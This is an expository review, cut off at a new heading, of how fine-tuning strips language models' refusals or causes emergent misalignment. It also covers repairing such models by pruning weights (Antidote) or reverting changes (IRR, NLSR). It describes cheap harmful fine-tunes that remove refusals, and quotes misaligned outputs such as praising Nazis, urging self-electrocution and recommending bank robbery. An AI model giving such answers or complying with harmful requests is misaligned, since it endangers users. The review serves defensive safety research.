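# Removing Harmful Fine-Tuning Changes from Language Models by Pruning Weights and Ablating Directions

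## How fine-tuning makes a model harmful, and the idea of cutting the harm out

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for one job, such as answering a company's customers or writing code in a house style. It can also undo the model's safety training, so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests or, more surprisingly, gives malicious answers on subjects the new examples never covered. Developers can respond by training the model again on good examples. Some researchers try a more direct repair, which is to find the parts of the model responsible for the damage and either delete them or restore them to their state before fine-tuning. Most of this work uses open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, though one major study examined OpenAI's GPT-4o.

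### Weights, activations and the weight update

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are arranged in matrices and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each token using those matrices. An engineer can change the weights permanently or change the activations every time the model runs.

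These models are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention alternates with small feed-forward networks. Attention works through parallel units called heads, which move information between token positions. The feed-forward networks consist of neurons and process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. It holds one vector per token, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information written along a direction stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so subtracting a direction can change all later computation. But the space has no preferred axes. Rotating it, together with the matrices that read from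 it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a harmful trait to correspond to a single coordinate.

Fine-tuning works on the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

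Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ the standing instructions that come before it, and $a_i$ the answer that the model should learn to give. The weight update $\Delta\theta$ is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Any weight change that makes the target answers more likely lowers this sum, and no term in it penalises side effects on safety.

Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition $BA$, so that the new matrix is $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ is 5,000 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 5,000, so there are only 320,000 numbers to train. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose matrices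 have a full rank of 12,288.

They also point out that subtracting $BA$ recovers the original matrix. Anyone who still has the original weights can discard the update, which removes the harm completely but also removes whatever useful behavior the fine-tuning was meant to add. The repair problem is therefore only interesting when the owner wants to keep most of what the model learned.

### Two kinds of damage

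Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers cost less than $0.20 and made it responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had a similar effect on both models. Ordinary instruction-following data also weakened refusals, though less, so a developer can do this by accident.

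Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a different effect, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and told users to electrocute themselves in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear after training on secure code, and it largely vanished when the requests said the same insecure code was for a security course. This suggests that the implied intent matters more than the code.

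That last control is less reliable than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found substantial misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the expected order.

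Emergent misalignment does not require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each of these datasets did more damage than the insecure code. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The study traces the effect to "persona latents", internal features that are active when text is in the voice of a particular kind of character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that requires both the question and the harmful content to fall outside the training subject, and the change to be more than a loss of competence. Under this definition, a model that learns bad medical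 advice and then gives more bad medical advice does not qualify.

Lost refusal and emergent misalignment probably need different repairs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its results on a standard benchmark of harmful requests did not change strongly. A model can also lack refusal without being misaligned in the emergent sense. Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safety training that complied with harmful queries but was not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly malicious about as readily as it did the safety-trained version.

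Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. In open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, they zeroed the weights that support harmful answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they zeroed weights chosen for their role in giving bad advice. The experiment shows that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment depend on largely different weights, but because the weights were zeroed before fine-tuning, it does not show what a repair made afterwards would achieve.

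The difference matters in practice because a harmful model may answer "hey I feel bored" by recommending a crime. Restoring refusal does not fix this, since no model should refuse that message.

### How researchers count the harm

The usual measure of lost refusal is the harmful score. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a study of repair by pruning, gave a model 1,000 harmful instructions and defined the score as the share of answers that a separate moderation model flagged as unsafe. It also reported fine-tune accuracy, which is how well the model still does the task its user wanted. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted the share that got a 5. Because definitions vary, scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

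The emergent misalignment rate needs a subtler judge, because the questions are harmless and a bad answer may contain no forbidden material. A second language model reads each answer and gives it two marks out of 100. In the prompts that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints, an alignment mark of 0 means completely misaligned with human values, and a coherence mark of 0 means nonsensical or irrelevant. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above a floor, usually 50. A common form of the rate is

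$$\text{EM rate} = \frac{\text{answers with alignment} < 30 \text{ and coherence} > 50}{\text{answers with coherence} > 50}$$

The coherence floor is needed because fine-tuning, and especially a crude repair, can make a model produce incoherent text, which a judge may give a low alignment score. The floor must apply to the denominator of the misalignment rate as well as the numerator. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, 20 of them misaligned. A crude repair then garbles 80 answers at random, and 4 of the 20 still readable are misaligned. The misaligned share of all answers has dropped from 20% to 4%, but the share of coherent answers is still 20%, so the repair has only made the model less coherent.

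The choice of denominator also changes reported misalignment rates. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and sampled 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent. The 54 misaligned answers were 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of the total. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also excludes refusals and stray code from the denominator, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sets the minimum coherence score at 70.

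The harmful score has no such floor. A moderation model doesn't flag incoherent text, so damaging a model badly enough reliably produces a good score. When Orgad and colleagues pruned a model and also disabled its refusals, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. They could still call the pruning selective, but only because the pruned models did nearly as well as before on most ordinary benchmarks. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of their intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

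Even when measured carefully, an emergent misalignment rate gives only a rough picture of how a model misbehaves. In the same experiment, Betley's team got 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Nadaf's judge model gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. Across eight open models and thirteen training sets, Domingues and colleagues found models that had nearly identical rates but misbehaved in quite different ways. A repair could plausibly lower the rate by removing one kind of misbehaviour while leaving another in place.

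### Excision and its rivals

Excision here means repairing a fine-tuned model by removing identified parts of it, without ordinary retraining. The repair can set weights to zero (pruning) or restore them to their values before fine-tuning. It can also remove directions in the activations by deleting the component of the residual stream along them.

The simplest alternative to cutting the harm out is brief retraining. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 200 benign examples after it had been fine-tuned on insecure code, and the misalignment disappeared from their tests. But the harm may remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass the standard questions yet still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Rao and colleagues first saw a misaligned model recover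 within 40 examples, then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

A filter on outputs blocks harmful text without changing the model, so it helps only while the filter's owner controls access to the model. Prevention acts earlier, during safety training or during the fine-tuning itself. Huang and colleagues tested four such defences and found that they failed when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes over the data, settings that users often need for the model to learn their task. Repairing the finished model is appealing because the repair does not depend on how the damage came about. Nadaf's results, however, favour prevention. Deleting a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while three attempts to edit the weights afterwards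 left the misaligned tendency in place.

### Four premises

The argument for excision needs four things to be true.

*The harm is concentrated in a small part of the model.* A LoRA update $BA$ has low rank, but it generally changes every entry of the weight matrix, so its low rank doesn't show that the harm is in a few weights. The premise would be doubtful if harm fell only in proportion to the share of the update removed, because removing the harm would then mean undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning.

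Cutting out the harm requires finding the weights or directions that cause it. Every method in this field ranks weights or directions by some score, but the score may not identify the ones responsible for the harm. A matched random control tests this by making the same cut to randomly chosen weights or directions of equal number, size or rank. The search has failed if the random cut reduces harm just as much, or if cutting the parts found with one set of harmful texts has no effect on other kinds of harm.

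*Cutting it removes the harm.* The cut might instead only suppress the harm, so that the model passes ordinary tests but can still readily misbehave. If the harm returns when a prompt contains a cue from the original training data, or after further training on harmless data, that suggests suppression. Relearning the harm from harmful examples is weaker evidence, because ten such examples were enough to strip the refusals from an undamaged GPT-3.5 Turbo. It would be stronger evidence if the repaired model relearned the harm faster than the original safe model learned it.

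Cutting the harm out assumes that little else in the model depends on what is removed. Lower benchmark scores, loss of the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, or excessive refusals would count against this assumption. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, for example, refused more harmless questions about personal finance. The method also cannot guarantee a clean separation. When the same team tried their technique on factual knowledge, they could not remove the knowledge without damaging other abilities.

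## Pruning the weights most active on harmful text

An obvious way to find the weights behind harmful answers is to look for those most active when the model processes harmful text. Huang and colleagues built a repair method called Antidote on this idea, posting it as a preprint in August 2024 and publishing it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. This early work used models that are now old, and it covers only lost refusal because nobody had yet described emergent misalignment. It is still a good starting point because the method is simple enough to show what scoring weights by their activity on harmful text can and cannot find.

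### How Antidote chooses weights

The method is for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model on them and runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers. The company can't be sure the examples are harmless. It has two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers.

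The company first trains a base model on the safe answers, then fine-tunes it on the customer's data. It then runs the fine-tuned model on its harmful question-and-answer pairs, scores every weight, and sets the highest-scoring fraction to zero, with no further training. Huang and colleagues report that scoring and pruning took 0.04 hours (under three minutes) on one H100 processor, compared with 1.7 hours for the two training stages.

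The score is called Wanda, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues devised it in 2023 for compressing language models. For a weight $w_j$ that multiplies an input $X_j$, it is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{X \in \mathcal{D}} |w_j| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of texts and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the size of that input over a whole text, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. Over one text, the weight adds $w_j X_j$ to the output of its layer, and the norm of that contribution is $|w_j| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$. So the score is the distance the layer's output would move if someone zeroed that weight and nothing else. People who compress models delete the weights with the lowest scores, because the model hardly misses them. Antidote deletes the ones with the highest.

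Suppose a neuron has three weights, and their inputs have different sizes on harmful and benign text:

| Weight | Input norm, harmful text | Score | Input norm, benign text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If we prune only one weight, scoring the weights on harmful text selects the 0.5, while scoring them on benign text selects the −2. Deleting the 0.5 is a good repair because it changes the neuron's output by 3 on harmful text but by only 0.5 on benign text.

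In real models, Antidote's score may select the wrong weights. The absolute value discards the sign, so a weight that pushes the model towards refusing can score as high as one that pushes it towards complying. The score also uses a weight's value after fine-tuning rather than how much fine-tuning changed it, so Antidote can delete a weight that barely changed.

A third limitation is that the choice of text affects the score only through the input norm, which is the same for all weights that read the same input. In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, 25 million weights share 5,000 norms. Switching from benign to harmful text can move a whole column of weights up or down the ranking, but the larger of two weights in the same column always ranks higher. Unless the norms differ a lot between the two kinds of text, both will select mostly the same weights.

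### What the pruning achieved

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B, and also tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful by default. The rest came from an ordinary task, usually SST2, in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. They scored the weights on another 2,000 harmful pairs. All the harmful material, including the test questions, came from BeaverTails, a public dataset. This makes the test favourable to the method, because the text used to find the harmful weights closely resembled both the harmful fine-tuning examples and the test questions.

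Across fine-tuning datasets with harmful shares from zero to 50%, Antidote lowered the average harmful score from 73.5 to 60.9, while average accuracy on SST2 fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. At the default share, the harmful score fell from 79.4 to 64.6. The drop was similar on Mistral-7B (80.3 to 64.8) and larger on Gemma-7B (80.9 to 59.4).

A model that gives unsafe answers to 60% of harmful requests has not been repaired, but these models were not very safe to begin with. Llama2-7B scored 52.3 after fine-tuning on data with no harmful examples. Another copy scored 52.8 after fine-tuning on partly harmful data at a learning rate so low that it learned almost nothing. The initial safety training had therefore probably left the model answering about half of the harmful requests unsafely. If so, fine-tuning with the default share of harmful examples added roughly 27 points, and Antidote removed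 about 15 of them.

Antidote did not reduce harmful answers from the model fine-tuned on clean data, which scored 52.3 without pruning and 52.9 with it. This is odd if the method finds the weights responsible for harmful answers, since that model still gave many of them.

The preprint includes one example of a repaired answer. When asked what to steal from General Dynamics, an American defence company, the unrepaired model recommended confidential documents about military contracts. The pruned model said to steal nothing, because the company's products are sensitive and classified. This reply is at least coherent, but one selected example can't show how often the pruned model's replies were coherent.

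The main choice left to the user is how much to prune. On SST2, Huang and colleagues found the following trade-off:

| Share of weights pruned | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.4 | 95.2 |
| 1% | 73.6 | 95.0 |
| 5% | 68.7 | 94.5 |
| 10% | 64.6 | 93.4 |
| 15% | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| 25% | 57.0 | 80.1 |

The first 1% of weights buys almost six points of safety for practically no loss of accuracy. Between 15% and 25%, the model loses 11 points of accuracy for a gain of two. The harmful score also seems to level off a little above 52, the score after clean fine-tuning. (The preprint gives 20% as the default share, but the main results, 64.6 and 93.35, are the ones it lists for 10%.)

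Pruning 10% of a model with 7 billion weights removes about 700 million of them. In their plain-language summary for the conference, Huang and colleagues describe removing "a few harmful parameters", which understates the number. The steep start of the curve is weak evidence that the harm is concentrated in a few weights, because the top 1% by this score are also the weights whose removal most disturbs the layers' outputs on harmful text, whatever the model is about to answer.

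SST2 is also a weak test of how much pruning damages the model, because the model only has to produce one of two words and could still do so after losing many of its other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, pruning lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%, a relative drop of about a quarter, even though Huang and colleagues had reduced the pruned share to 5% for this task. After 40 passes over the training data instead of 20, pruning lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 13.9%.

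The preprint's summary understates this loss of accuracy. It gives the average drop on GSM8K across five learning rates as 0.38 percentage points, but the figures in the accompanying table average 17.32% without Antidote and 13.86% with it, a drop of 3.46 points. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, still describes Antidote as working with minimal loss of accuracy, which is fair for sentiment labels but not for mathematics.

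### Does repair after training avoid the problem of training settings?

Defences that act before or during fine-tuning fail at high learning rates or after many passes over the data, because such training can move the weights far from their safe starting point even with the defence in place. Huang and colleagues argue that a repair made after fine-tuning should be less sensitive to these settings.

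Their GSM8K results partly support this. They compared Antidote with Lisa, which alternates between the customer's examples and safe ones while limiting how far the weights move, and with LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal representations:

| Method | Harmful score, learning rate 0.00001 | Harmful score, learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Lisa | 64.4 | 77.3 |
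| LDIFS | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| Antidote | 65.6 | 68.8 |

At the high learning rate, Lisa and LDIFS were nearly useless, while Antidote still helped. Similarly, going from one pass to 40 raised Lisa's harmful score from 55.4 to 75.0, but Antidote's only from 61.5 to 63.6. The other defences' good scores after light fine-tuning are also less impressive because the models had hardly learned the task. After one pass, the model solved 4.5% of the problems with Lisa, 13.6% with Antidote and 21.0% with no defence.

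So Antidote was steadier than these methods, but the general argument for pruning after training is weaker than the results. Although the pruning step doesn't use the learning rate as an input, its success still depends on where training put the harm. If one training run concentrates the harm in weights with high scores and another spreads it thinly over weights with low scores, the same pruning step will work on the first model and fail on the second.

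Antidote also has its own setting, the share of weights to prune, and the best value seems to vary with the task. Huang and colleagues moved from 20% to 5% for mathematics. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which used Antidote as a baseline, also tried several values and settled on 5%. To choose a share, a company would have to test a few on each customer's model, measuring both safety and performance on the customer's task. This takes little compute compared with training, but it means the method still depends on the details of each case.

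### Later tests on newer models

The most informative rerun of Antidote is in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a comparison for a different defence. The paper tested Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B. Its safety training used 10,000 examples, half of them harmless questions with helpful answers, and was more effective than the original study's. After fine-tuning on clean mathematics problems, Llama3-8B had a harmful score of only 2.2, so a repair could show nearly full recovery. That was hardly possible in the original study, where the starting score was already above 50.

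It did not show it on Llama3-8B:

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 21.4 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| 50% | 71.3 | 65.4 |

The averages are 36.8 and 36.4. Antidote helped modestly when there was a lot of damage to repair, but made things slightly worse when there was little. Its score also rose steeply with the share of harmful data. In the original experiments, the score had stayed between 61 and 65 for every share from 5% to 50%, which was part of the evidence that the repair works regardless of how the damage came about. That stability may have been partly due to the poor starting point, since a score that begins above 50 has less room to rise.

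This comparison also has problems. Accuracy on the mathematics task averaged 45.1% with Antidote and 39.3% without it. Deleting weights does not usually improve a model's arithmetic, so the pruned models had probably been trained somewhat differently, in which case the table does not isolate the effect of pruning. A second table in the same paper also gives Antidote's harmful score at a 10% harmful share as 12.9 instead of 21.4, with a spread of 7.6 points between runs. Antidote looked much better on the other two models. At the same share, the harmful score fell from 26.1 to 5.9 on Gemma2-9B and from 11.3 to 4.5 on Qwen2-7B, and accuracy again rose a little.

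This suggests that Antidote's benefit varies a great deal with the model and the training run, but it doesn't show that the method fails on newer models. The original tables could not reveal this variation because they gave one number per setting and no error bars.

Pruning may harm open-ended writing more than the first study suggested. Huang and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the model's replies to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate fell from 43.3% to 41.8% on 122 test prompts. In the rerun on Llama3-8B, it fell from 32.7% to 14.7%, while the harmful score fell from 23.7 to 8.7. When general writing gets that much worse, some of the apparent gain in safety may just be a loss of competence, and the harmful score can't distinguish between the two.

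Ham and colleagues also used a moderation model to filter harmful examples out of the customer's data before fine-tuning. With no other defence, this cut the average harmful score on Llama3-8B from 36.8 to 1.7. Adding Antidote lowered it to 1.2. The filter had an advantage, since they had fine-tuned it on the same BeaverTails collection that supplied the harmful examples. Still, a company that can read its customers' data would do better to start by filtering it. Pruning is more useful to someone who receives a damaged model and had no control over its training.

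### Does the score find the harm?

Antidote lowers harmful scores at least sometimes, but it also deletes hundreds of millions of influential weights, which might lower the scores even if those weights have no special connection to harm. Huang and colleagues ran two comparisons that help test this possibility. They take the first as evidence that the harmful dataset is necessary, but the results provide little support for that conclusion.

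In the first comparison, they scored the weights on the customer's data after removing the harmful examples, so the ranking came from benign text alone. Averaged over four harmful shares from 5% to 50%, the fine-tuned models' harmful score was 78.8 before pruning, 68.5 after pruning based on benign text, and 67.4 after pruning based on harmful text. Using benign text therefore lowered the score by 10.3 points, about nine-tenths of the 11.5-point reduction with harmful text.

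The remaining gap of 1.1 points is close to what chance could produce. On 1,000 test questions, a score near 68 has a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. For the average of four differences between independent runs, the error is about one point, or somewhat less if every run used the same questions. The gap favoured harmful text at all four shares, so there may be a small real effect.

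The second comparison tested how many harmful examples the method needs, and Huang and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 are enough. With no examples, the method ranks weights by size alone, and the harmful score was 72.1. It was 70.6 with five harmful examples and 69.3 with 1,000, and going from 1,000 to 5,000 made no difference. If these runs started from the default model, which scored 79.4, then deleting the largest weights accounted for about seven of the ten points by which 1,000 examples lowered the score. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, because the text supplies only one number per input and the rest of the ranking depends on the sizes of the weights.

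Antidote can still reasonably be defended, because both comparisons report only the harmful score. Ranking weights on the customer's benign data should select the weights that the customer's task depends on, so pruning them may have reduced accuracy much more for the same gain in safety. If so, ranking on harmful text would still be the better method. Huang and colleagues did not publish the accuracies needed to check this.

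Another result makes the general explanation more plausible. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares an author with Antidote, added random perturbations to the weights of harmfully fine-tuned models. The harmful score fell, even though random noise contains no information about where the harm is. Accuracy on the customer's task also fell. The noise may have garbled some answers, which a moderation model would then pass as safe. Or perhaps harmful fine-tuning is fragile, and almost any disturbance partly restores the model's earlier behavior.

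The second possibility would explain why Antidote did not help the model fine-tuned on clean data. That model's unsafe answers predated the customer's examples, so there was no recent change to disturb. The result would be the same if the score identified what harmful fine-tuning had added, but the formula does not distinguish new contributions from old ones.

Huang and colleagues have evidence that pruning moves the model back towards its safe state. They compared the internal representations of the safe and fine-tuned models on the same safety examples, and found that pruning made the distance between them much smaller. This counts against the idea that pruning only makes the model output garbage. It doesn't show that the choice of weights mattered, because they didn't take the same measurement after pruning random weights or the weights most active on benign text.

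For Antidote, the benign-text ranking is a better control than the usual random selection of equally many weights because, like Antidote, it selects influential weights. Antidote prunes the weights with the largest effect on the layers' outputs. Pruning random weights would disturb the model less and probably reduce harm less, even if Antidote's score had no connection with harm.

The comparison should also be made at an equal loss of capability. Researchers could prune increasing shares of weights under each ranking, then compare harmful scores, counting only coherent answers, at the point where both versions have lost, say, two points on GSM8K. If the model pruned with the harmful-text ranking were clearly safer at that point, the ranking would be picking out weights specific to harm. Similar scores would mean that Antidote works by damaging the model generally until its most fragile behaviors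 disappear.

Later work changes both the score and the controls. Orgad and colleagues keep the score's sign and protect weights that ordinary tasks need from pruning. Other methods edit only the weight changes made during fine-tuning, so they cannot delete what the model learned beforehand.

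## Reverting only the parts that fine-tuning damaged

When Antidote sets a weight to zero, it discards what fine-tuning added and also everything the weight did before. A gentler repair undoes only the recent change. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, deleting it shifts it by 0.52, while restoring its old value shifts it by only 0.02. For original weights $\theta_0$ and a weight update $\Delta\theta$, the repaired model is

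$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_0 + m \odot \Delta\theta$$

where $m$ holds a 1 for each change to keep and a 0 for each change to undo, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If every entry of $m$ is 0, the result is the original model with all its abilities. Deletion has no such safe end point, since zeroing every weight destroys the model. Reversion should therefore spare what the model could do before fine-tuning. This isn't guaranteed, because a mixture of old and new weights is a model that no training run ever produced.

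Reversion needs a reference model, usually the original. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) separates repairs that remove harmful parameters, such as Antidote, from a larger group that draws on an aligned model. A company that fine-tunes its own models has a reference, as does anyone working from a public model, but someone who receives a model of unknown origin does not. The reference's own safety also limits the result, because copying weights back from a model that answers half of all harmful requests is unlikely to produce one that refuses them.

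All the experiments below concern lost refusal, not emergent misalignment.

### IRR: undo some changes and adjust the rest

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called IRR, for "identify, remove and recalibrate", which they published the next year as *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025). It identifies the changes in $\Delta\theta$ that make the model unsafe, removes them, and adjusts the changes that remain. In the notation above,

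$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_0 + m \odot (\Delta\theta + c)$$

where $c$ is the adjustment.

Judging whether a change is unsafe requires some record of what safety training did to the weights. A common choice is the safety vector, which is the weights of a safe model minus those of an unsafe version of it. If safety training raised an important weight and fine-tuning lowered it again, that change is a natural candidate for removal. The unsafe version is easy to make, but *LSSF* (2026), a later repair method, warns that the difference between the two models mixes a drift away from safety with a general loss of ability. It therefore extracts only a low-rank part of the difference to use for repair.

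The adjustment $c$ is there because the removed changes may also have helped with the user's task. Other weights can sometimes make up for the loss. In a single layer, let $R$ be the matrix of removed changes and $C$ a correction confined to the weights whose changes were kept. A least-squares version of the idea chooses $C$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in \text{task text}} \| (C - R)\,x \|^2$$

so that the layer's output on task text stays as close as possible to what it was before the removal.

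Wu and colleagues tested IRR on fully fine-tuned and LoRA models. They report that it made the models much safer against harmful questions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) while maintaining task performance. Their main runs used ordinary task data, so the results mostly show IRR repairing accidental damage. They did not compare IRR with Antidote.

### NLSR: copy from a model safer than the original

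Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, restored selected parts of a model from a strengthened reference. They began with two LoRA updates to the same base model. One, $W_0$, came from training on 2,000 safe answers. The other, $W_a$, came from further training on 2,000 pairs of harmful and harmless answers, which made the model safer. They then continued along the line from the first to the second:

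$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0$$

The paper sets $\beta = 0.9$, so an entry that rose from 0.20 to 0.30 between the two stages becomes 0.39 in the reference. The strengthened model refused nearly all harmful instructions, and its scores on small tests of general ability changed little.

The next step finds the parts of the reference that matter for safety. Yi and colleagues ran it on safety examples and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which each layer's output varied. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, then

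$$\hat W = U U^{\top} W$$

is the part of the weight matrix that writes along them. They marked the largest 20% of entries in $\hat W$ as safety-critical. The paper calls these "neurons", but its masks pick out positions inside the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, which are smaller than neurons in the usual sense.

A layer needs repair if its safety-critical part has drifted away from the reference. Let $W'_{e,j}$ be that part of layer $j$ in the reference and $W'_{t,j}$ the same part in the fine-tuned model. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors:

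$$S_j = \frac{\langle W'_{e,j},\, W'_{t,j}\rangle}{\|W'_{e,j}\|\,\|W'_{t,j}\|}$$

Yi and colleagues ranked the layers by similarity and gave each a probability of being left alone,

$$P_j = P_L + \frac{\delta\, r_j}{N}$$

where $r_j$ is the layer's rank, $N$ the number of layers, $\delta$ a fixed increment and $P_L$ a base probability, set to 0.5. A random draw then decides. Damaged layers are more likely to be repaired, but a badly damaged one can still miss out by chance.

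In the chosen layers, the safety-critical entries come from the reference and the others from the fine-tuned model. With $M^A$ and $M^B$ marking the critical positions, the published formula for the new layer is

$$(M^B \odot B_e)(M^A \odot A_e) + \big((1-M^B)\odot B_t\big)\big((1-M^A)\odot A_t\big)$$

Taken literally, this drops the two products of critical entries in one matrix and ordinary entries in the other. Copying the entries into $A$ and $B$ before multiplying would keep both products. The difference could matter to anyone reimplementing the method from the paper.

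Yi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 5% of which were harmful in the standard setting. SST2 and GSM8K are the sentiment and mathematics tasks also used to test Antidote, and in AGNEWS the model identifies the subject of a news article.

| Model and task | Harmful score before repair | After | Accuracy before repair (%) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SST2 | 56.6 | 20.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
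| Llama3-8B, AGNEWS | 55.7 | 19.7 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 53.2 | 15.4 | 51.0 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SST2 | 53.1 | 18.4 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 56.3 | 36.4 | 96.0 | 96.1 |

Repairing a model trained on 10% harmful data lowered its score on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, from 76.1 to 23.3. The improvement therefore extended beyond questions from the collection that supplied the harmful training examples.

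These reductions are larger than those Antidote achieved in its original tests, and the mathematics score did not fall. But Yi and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally. They object that Antidote removes weights without regard to their use in the task. The starting models and safety training also differed, so the two sets of results don't show which repair is better.

The paper includes the random control that Antidote lacked. Copying randomly chosen regions from the reference lowered the harmful score on SST2 from 56.6 to 46.1, while copying the regions chosen by the paper's method lowered it to 20.4. Choosing them with Wanda, the score that Antidote uses, gave 31.4. So the choice of weights matters a good deal, and Wanda is fairly good at finding weights to restore, even though the evidence that it finds weights to delete was thin. A mistake also does less harm here,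 because an entry copied back unnecessarily still works roughly as it did before.

When Yi and colleagues restored a smaller share of positions, the harmful score rose on both AGNEWS and GSM8K, but task accuracy improved. Restoring very few positions was therefore not enough to keep the harmful score low, at least with this way of choosing them.

How much of the success comes from reversion? When Yi and colleagues left out the strengthening step, the harmful score after repair was 44.4 on AGNEWS and 41.5 on GSM8K. With it, the scores in the same comparison were 29.9 and 25.1. Without the strengthened reference, the repair kept less than half of its benefit. Much of what NLSR does is better described as adding safety than as undoing damage. (The 29.9 and 25.1 also disagree with the 19.7 and 15.4 in the main results, although the stated settings are the same. The random choice of layers might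 explain part of the gap.)

How well the method works also depends heavily on how the developer originally made the model safe. The repaired models scored between 17.0 and 31.9 after four kinds of training on preferences between answers, but when the developer had trained only on safe answers, the repair lowered the score only from 53.3 to 46.6.

### Letting the gradient choose

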